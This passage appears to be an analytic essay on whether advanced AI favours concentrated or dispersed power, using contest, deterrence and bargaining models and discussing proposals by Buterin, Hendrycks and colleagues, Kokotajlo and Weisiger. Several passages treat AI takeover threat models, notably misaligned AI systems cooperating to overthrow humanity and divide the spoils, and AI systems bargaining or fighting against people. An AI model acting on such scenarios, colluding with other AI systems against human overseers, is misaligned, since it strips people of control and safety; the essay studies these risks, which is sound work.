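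In an all-out war, then, having several systems is better for people than a single random winner only if the contest is indecisive and the others gang up. If the others gang up in a decisive contest, having several systems is much worse. The argument for several systems is stronger if they divide resources instead of fighting to the end. A guaranteed tenth of the world's resources would keep everyone alive, while a 10 percent chance of getting all of them would leave people with nothing nine times out of ten.

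The 10 percent chances must also be independent. Abram Demski points out in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If all the systems turn out alike, there is a 10 percent chance that every one is friendly and a 90 percent chance that none is, and adding more systems does not change those odds.

### When an attack stops paying

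Another argument for dispersal needs neither strong walls nor friendly AI. It relies on the chance that others will catch an attacker and punish it. Suppose an attack is worth B if nobody detects it and costs the attacker L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, the attack pays only if

(1 − d) × B > d × L, which means d < B/(B + L)

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the punishment is 100, a detection chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter it. If the gain is 100, it takes 50 percent, and if the gain is 1,000, it takes about 91 percent. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell study this kind of opponent, a "covert adversary" that will cheat unless it is too likely to get caught.

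Detection may also become more likely as the attack gets bigger. If each person involved has a 1 percent chance of exposing a secret plan, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent with ten people and 63 percent with a hundred. Richard Bejtlich, a computer security specialist, made a related point in 2009 when he argued that an intruder who needs to stay hidden in a network has to avoid every alarm, while the defender needs only one to go off. This reverses the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time.

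Each saying can be true of some attacks. A defender has many chances to catch a spy who stays in a network for months, but very few to stop a weapon that does its damage in an hour.

The condition fails in several cases that matter for AI. If victory eliminates everyone who could punish the attacker, L is zero unless they learn of the attack beforehand. L is also close to zero if nobody can tell who attacked, as might happen with a pathogen, or if the attacker doesn't mind dying. When software carries out a plan, there are no staff who might talk, so the chance of exposure no longer rises with the size of the plan.

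A commenter on *the technology of liberalism* argues that the strong can always hurt the weak, but can do so with impunity only if the weak can't hurt them back. On this view, dispersal protects people even where θ is high, because it spreads the ability to retaliate, which doesn't require the ability to defend.

### The argument for a monopoly

The argument for concentration starts with weapons that are cheap and have no good defense. A common example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognize. As training AI gets cheaper, more actors will be able to design such weapons. Threats of retaliation may restrain two or three governments but not thousands of groups, some of which don't care about survival, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of groups. A central authority would therefore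 have to get the strongest AI first and use its lead to stop everyone else.

Some proponents add that spending on defense has to grow exponentially as threats and actors multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. They point to missile defense, which an enemy can defeat with more missiles, faster missiles or a bomb in a shipping container.

The fortification model doesn't support the claim of exponential growth. When defense has the advantage, one wall can stop any number of raiders. If each raider comes by a route that needs its own wall, the number of walls grows linearly with the number of routes, though building them all would still be ruinous.

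Those walls work by making raids unprofitable, so they say little about attackers who don't care about profit. For such attackers, suppose instead that each layer of defense lets one attack in ten through, and that the aim is to keep the expected number of successful attacks at 0.01. Each attacker tries each kind of weapon once. (This calculation is new and simplifies a great deal.)

| Attackers | Kinds of weapon | Layers needed against each kind | Layers in total |
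|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7 | 700 |

A hundred times as many attackers require only two more layers. The total grows slightly faster than the number of kinds of weapon. A filter that removes one virus from the air usually removes others too, so not every combination of weapons needs its own defense. If every combination did, the total would grow exponentially, because ten kinds can be combined in 1,023 ways.

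The calculation also assumes that layers exist and fail independently. If there is no defense against one cheap weapon, the other 99 sets of layers don't help. The monopoly argument depends mainly on this possibility, and the claim about growth rates adds little. Buterin has replied that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another, as when cannons defeated castles without clearly making warfare as a whole easier for attackers. That is a good answer about conquest, which requires winning overall, but it doesn't work for a weapon that could kill most people by itself.

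### When the monopolist is the predator

A ruler powerful enough to stop everyone else's weapons can also take whatever it wants. In the model of protection, one ruler wastes much less than rival lords but keeps the whole gain. Buterin writes in *d/acc* that the center is often the source of risk. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, a report on a later essay, lists his three centers of power as the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society, and says people may fear any of them that becomes too strong.

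*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to reach superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime. An American monopoly could empower dictators inside the country, and China might start a preventive war before the monopoly existed.

By the rough standard of the catastrophe formula, a monopolist is safer than a hundred careful actors only if its yearly chance of causing an equally bad outcome, including tyranny, is lower than their combined risk. The monopolist's chance may well be lower, but it could also stay high for much longer if nobody is left who can remove it from power.

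Some defenders of concentration think that even a very unequal outcome would be tolerable. They argue that with enough AI labor, a tiny share of total output could give everyone a good life, so a few generous people among the powerful could pay for it. Anyone who tried to stop them would face retaliation with weapons that nobody can defend against. But this deterrence requires an oligarchy of several armed powers, because under a single ruler nobody else could retaliate.

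Critics answer that ordinary people gained political influence when they became dangerous, as when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. Others reply that China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years, so workers' economic value probably mattered more than their ability to fight. If AI can both fight and work, ordinary people may lose both sources of influence.

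Kokotajlo favors something less extreme than a monopoly. He agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI is not the only path, and he wants an international body, which he compares to the UN Security Council, to regulate development. He also thinks defending against attacks is not always an option. Societies mostly deal with murder by catching murderers, because protecting everybody from every possible attack isn't feasible.

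### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping a few powerful states in balance while denying dangerous AI to everyone else. They call the balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centers. They think the leading powers are already in this situation.

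They worry about two kinds of advantage. One would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by disabling their infrastructure. The other, which they call a strategic monopoly, would also remove nuclear deterrence.

Whether the threat is credible depends on how much AI would shift power, which makes this a version of Fearon's commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A commenter who had studied the question puts the chance below 10 percent, mainly because it is so hard to disable every nuclear weapon that could be used in retaliation.

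Whether a state gains from sabotaging a rival's AI project depends heavily on how likely the project is to give the rival a decisive advantage. As a rough illustration, suppose a state would lose 100 from either domination by the rival or a major war, and sabotage stops the project half of the time. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 50 percent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 25, so it is worthwhile as long as the risk that it starts a war is below 25 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, that limit falls to 5 percent. Both limits are lower if the rival can rebuild.

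The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend mostly reduce the risk of war or the harm it would do. They want states to agree on clear escalation ladders, so that each knows what response to expect. They also want states to build data centers far from cities and make them more transparent. Transparency matters for deterrence too, because a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about.

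Their plan works only if θ is high for data centers, meaning that they are easier to attack than to protect. If software becomes as secure as Buterin hopes, rivals will have to sabotage data centers with missiles instead of cyberattacks, which is much more likely to start a war. Terrorists have no data centers to threaten, so against them the plan relies on keeping N small. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the files that contain trained models, and companies would block malicious use.

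### Whether AI makes conquest easy

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that such an advantage is likely. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that an AI with broadly human abilities or better would give the country that has it real military benefits, but smaller ones than many people expect. He gives two reasons, one about intelligence and one about speed.

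Good strategy has limits against an unpredictable opponent. If a defender guards one of two mountain passes at random, even a perfect planner gets through only half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have failed, and the best plan an AI could have found would still have been a gamble. This limit applies to the choice of plans, not to how much better one side's weapons can become.

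Weisiger expects rivals to catch up in weapons. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and equipment doesn't survive for long, so an army can fight only as fast as its factories replace its losses. He thinks a large advantage is most plausible in cyberattack, but sees no reliable way for an AI to reach critical systems that are cut off from the internet. This barrier is imperfect, since the Stuxnet worm reached isolated machines and damaged Iranian centrifuges. Even a decisive victory might not bring control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

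In the models, these claims amount to low decisiveness and a low θ against prepared defenders. In Fearon's model, a small shift in power need not cause a preventive war. Weisiger doesn't expect one either, unless leaders wrongly believe that AI will be decisive.

His argument also relies on nuclear weapons staying easier to hide than to find. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have advanced as much as it would have in about a century at the old pace, while the United States would still be putting its new missile submarines into service. Pruet and colleagues don't forecast this, and they list its effect on offense and defense as an open question.

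The table sets out what each position needs to be true.

| Position | Decisiveness | Attack effectiveness, θ | Strong actors | What actors can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology (Buterin) | A lead doesn't keep growing | Low, or possible to lower | Many | New diseases and software flaws, early |
| Several AI systems (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | Low enough for weaker sides to keep a share | Attacks slow enough for defenses to be ready | Several | Less important |
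| Detection and punishment | The punishers survive an attack | Can be high | Enough to punish | Who attacked |
| Monopoly | One success may be enough | High for at least one cheap weapon | One, or very few | Dangerous work anywhere |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Superintelligence may settle everything | High against data centers | A few states | Rivals' AI projects |
| Hard conquest (Weisiger) | Low | Low against prepared defenders | A few major armies | Rivals' new weapons, in time to copy or counter |

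### What AI changes in the models

**Copying.** Land that one side wins is land the other side loses, but a follower can copy a leader's AI without taking it away. The contest models in this literature mostly leave this out, and the Lag-Attack-Defense model includes only a fixed delay. A small extension of Hirshleifer's dynamics suggests how much copying could matter. Suppose the contested resource is AI capability and m = 1.5. Each fight turns a lead of 1.5 to 1 into 1.84 to 1. If copying then shrinks the lead to its square root, it falls to 1.36 to 1, and the balance recovers. More generally, if copying raises the lead to the power 1 − c, the balance is stable when

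m × (1 − c) < 1

Copying can keep power dispersed even in decisive contests, but c must exceed one third at m = 1.5 and one half at m = 2. Copying also spreads dangerous abilities to everyone who can copy. Because it doesn't spread chips, proposals to limit the number of actors focus on chips.

The Lag-Attack-Defense model covers the speed of preparation, and Fearon's covers a one-time shift in power, but none of the models includes rapid change in θ itself during negotiations. The concern about such change rests for now on argument alone, but it is plausible, because a deal that matches today's strength is of little use if strength changes every few months.

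**Verification.** Formal models show the value of verification. In Fearon's example of private information, the two states would always settle if state 2 could prove its strength. AI's effect on verification is less clear. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show how big a data center is but not what runs on it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure, which would make people and AI systems likely to disagree about who would win a war. AI might also make lie detection reliable enough for governments to trust one another's promises, but that is speculation. Learning more about a rival's progress could alarm a government as easily as reassure it.

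The bargaining models also show the value of binding commitments. In the example of the growing state, an enforceable promise would leave each state 50 better off than war. One suggestion is to build AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. Buterin describes another, in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so nobody could quietly exempt their own. Both ideas are argued without a worked model, and the second would put a central shutoff into a program for decentralization.

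Commitments also help only those who can make them. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, Lukas Finnveden expects several AI systems with bad aims to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and divide what they gain. Another participant suggests that one of them might prefer to side with people if that got it, say, 80 percent of the future instead of a third. Thane Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce such a deal or trust any tool the AI supplied for checking it. If he is right, better commitment technology could make AI systems more dangerous to everyone else by helping them keep peace with one another.

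Goldstein applies the bargaining models only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If one side is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, it will accept only a division that gives it everything.

Many of the restraints in the models work because people are useful to one another. Traders fear losing partners, and a lord who expects to stay leaves his farmers enough seed to plant again. Writers on AI often argue that these restraints would disappear if machines did the work, but they rarely model this. Suppose a farmer grows 100 units of grain and eats 30, while a machine grows 100 and uses 10 in upkeep. The farmer is worth at most 70 to the lord and the machine is worth 90, so the lord gains at least 20 by replacing the farmer, even if he has no wish to harm anyone.

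Rivalry between lords would add to the pressure to stop supporting the farmers. If a lord who keeps his farmers spends his surplus of 70 on arms against a rival who spends 90, he wins 44 percent of the time at m = 1 and 38 percent at m = 2. In this example, dispersed power protects people from a single tyrant but also penalizes each ruler who keeps supporting them. A monopolist could support the farmers without that penalty, but no rival would force him to.
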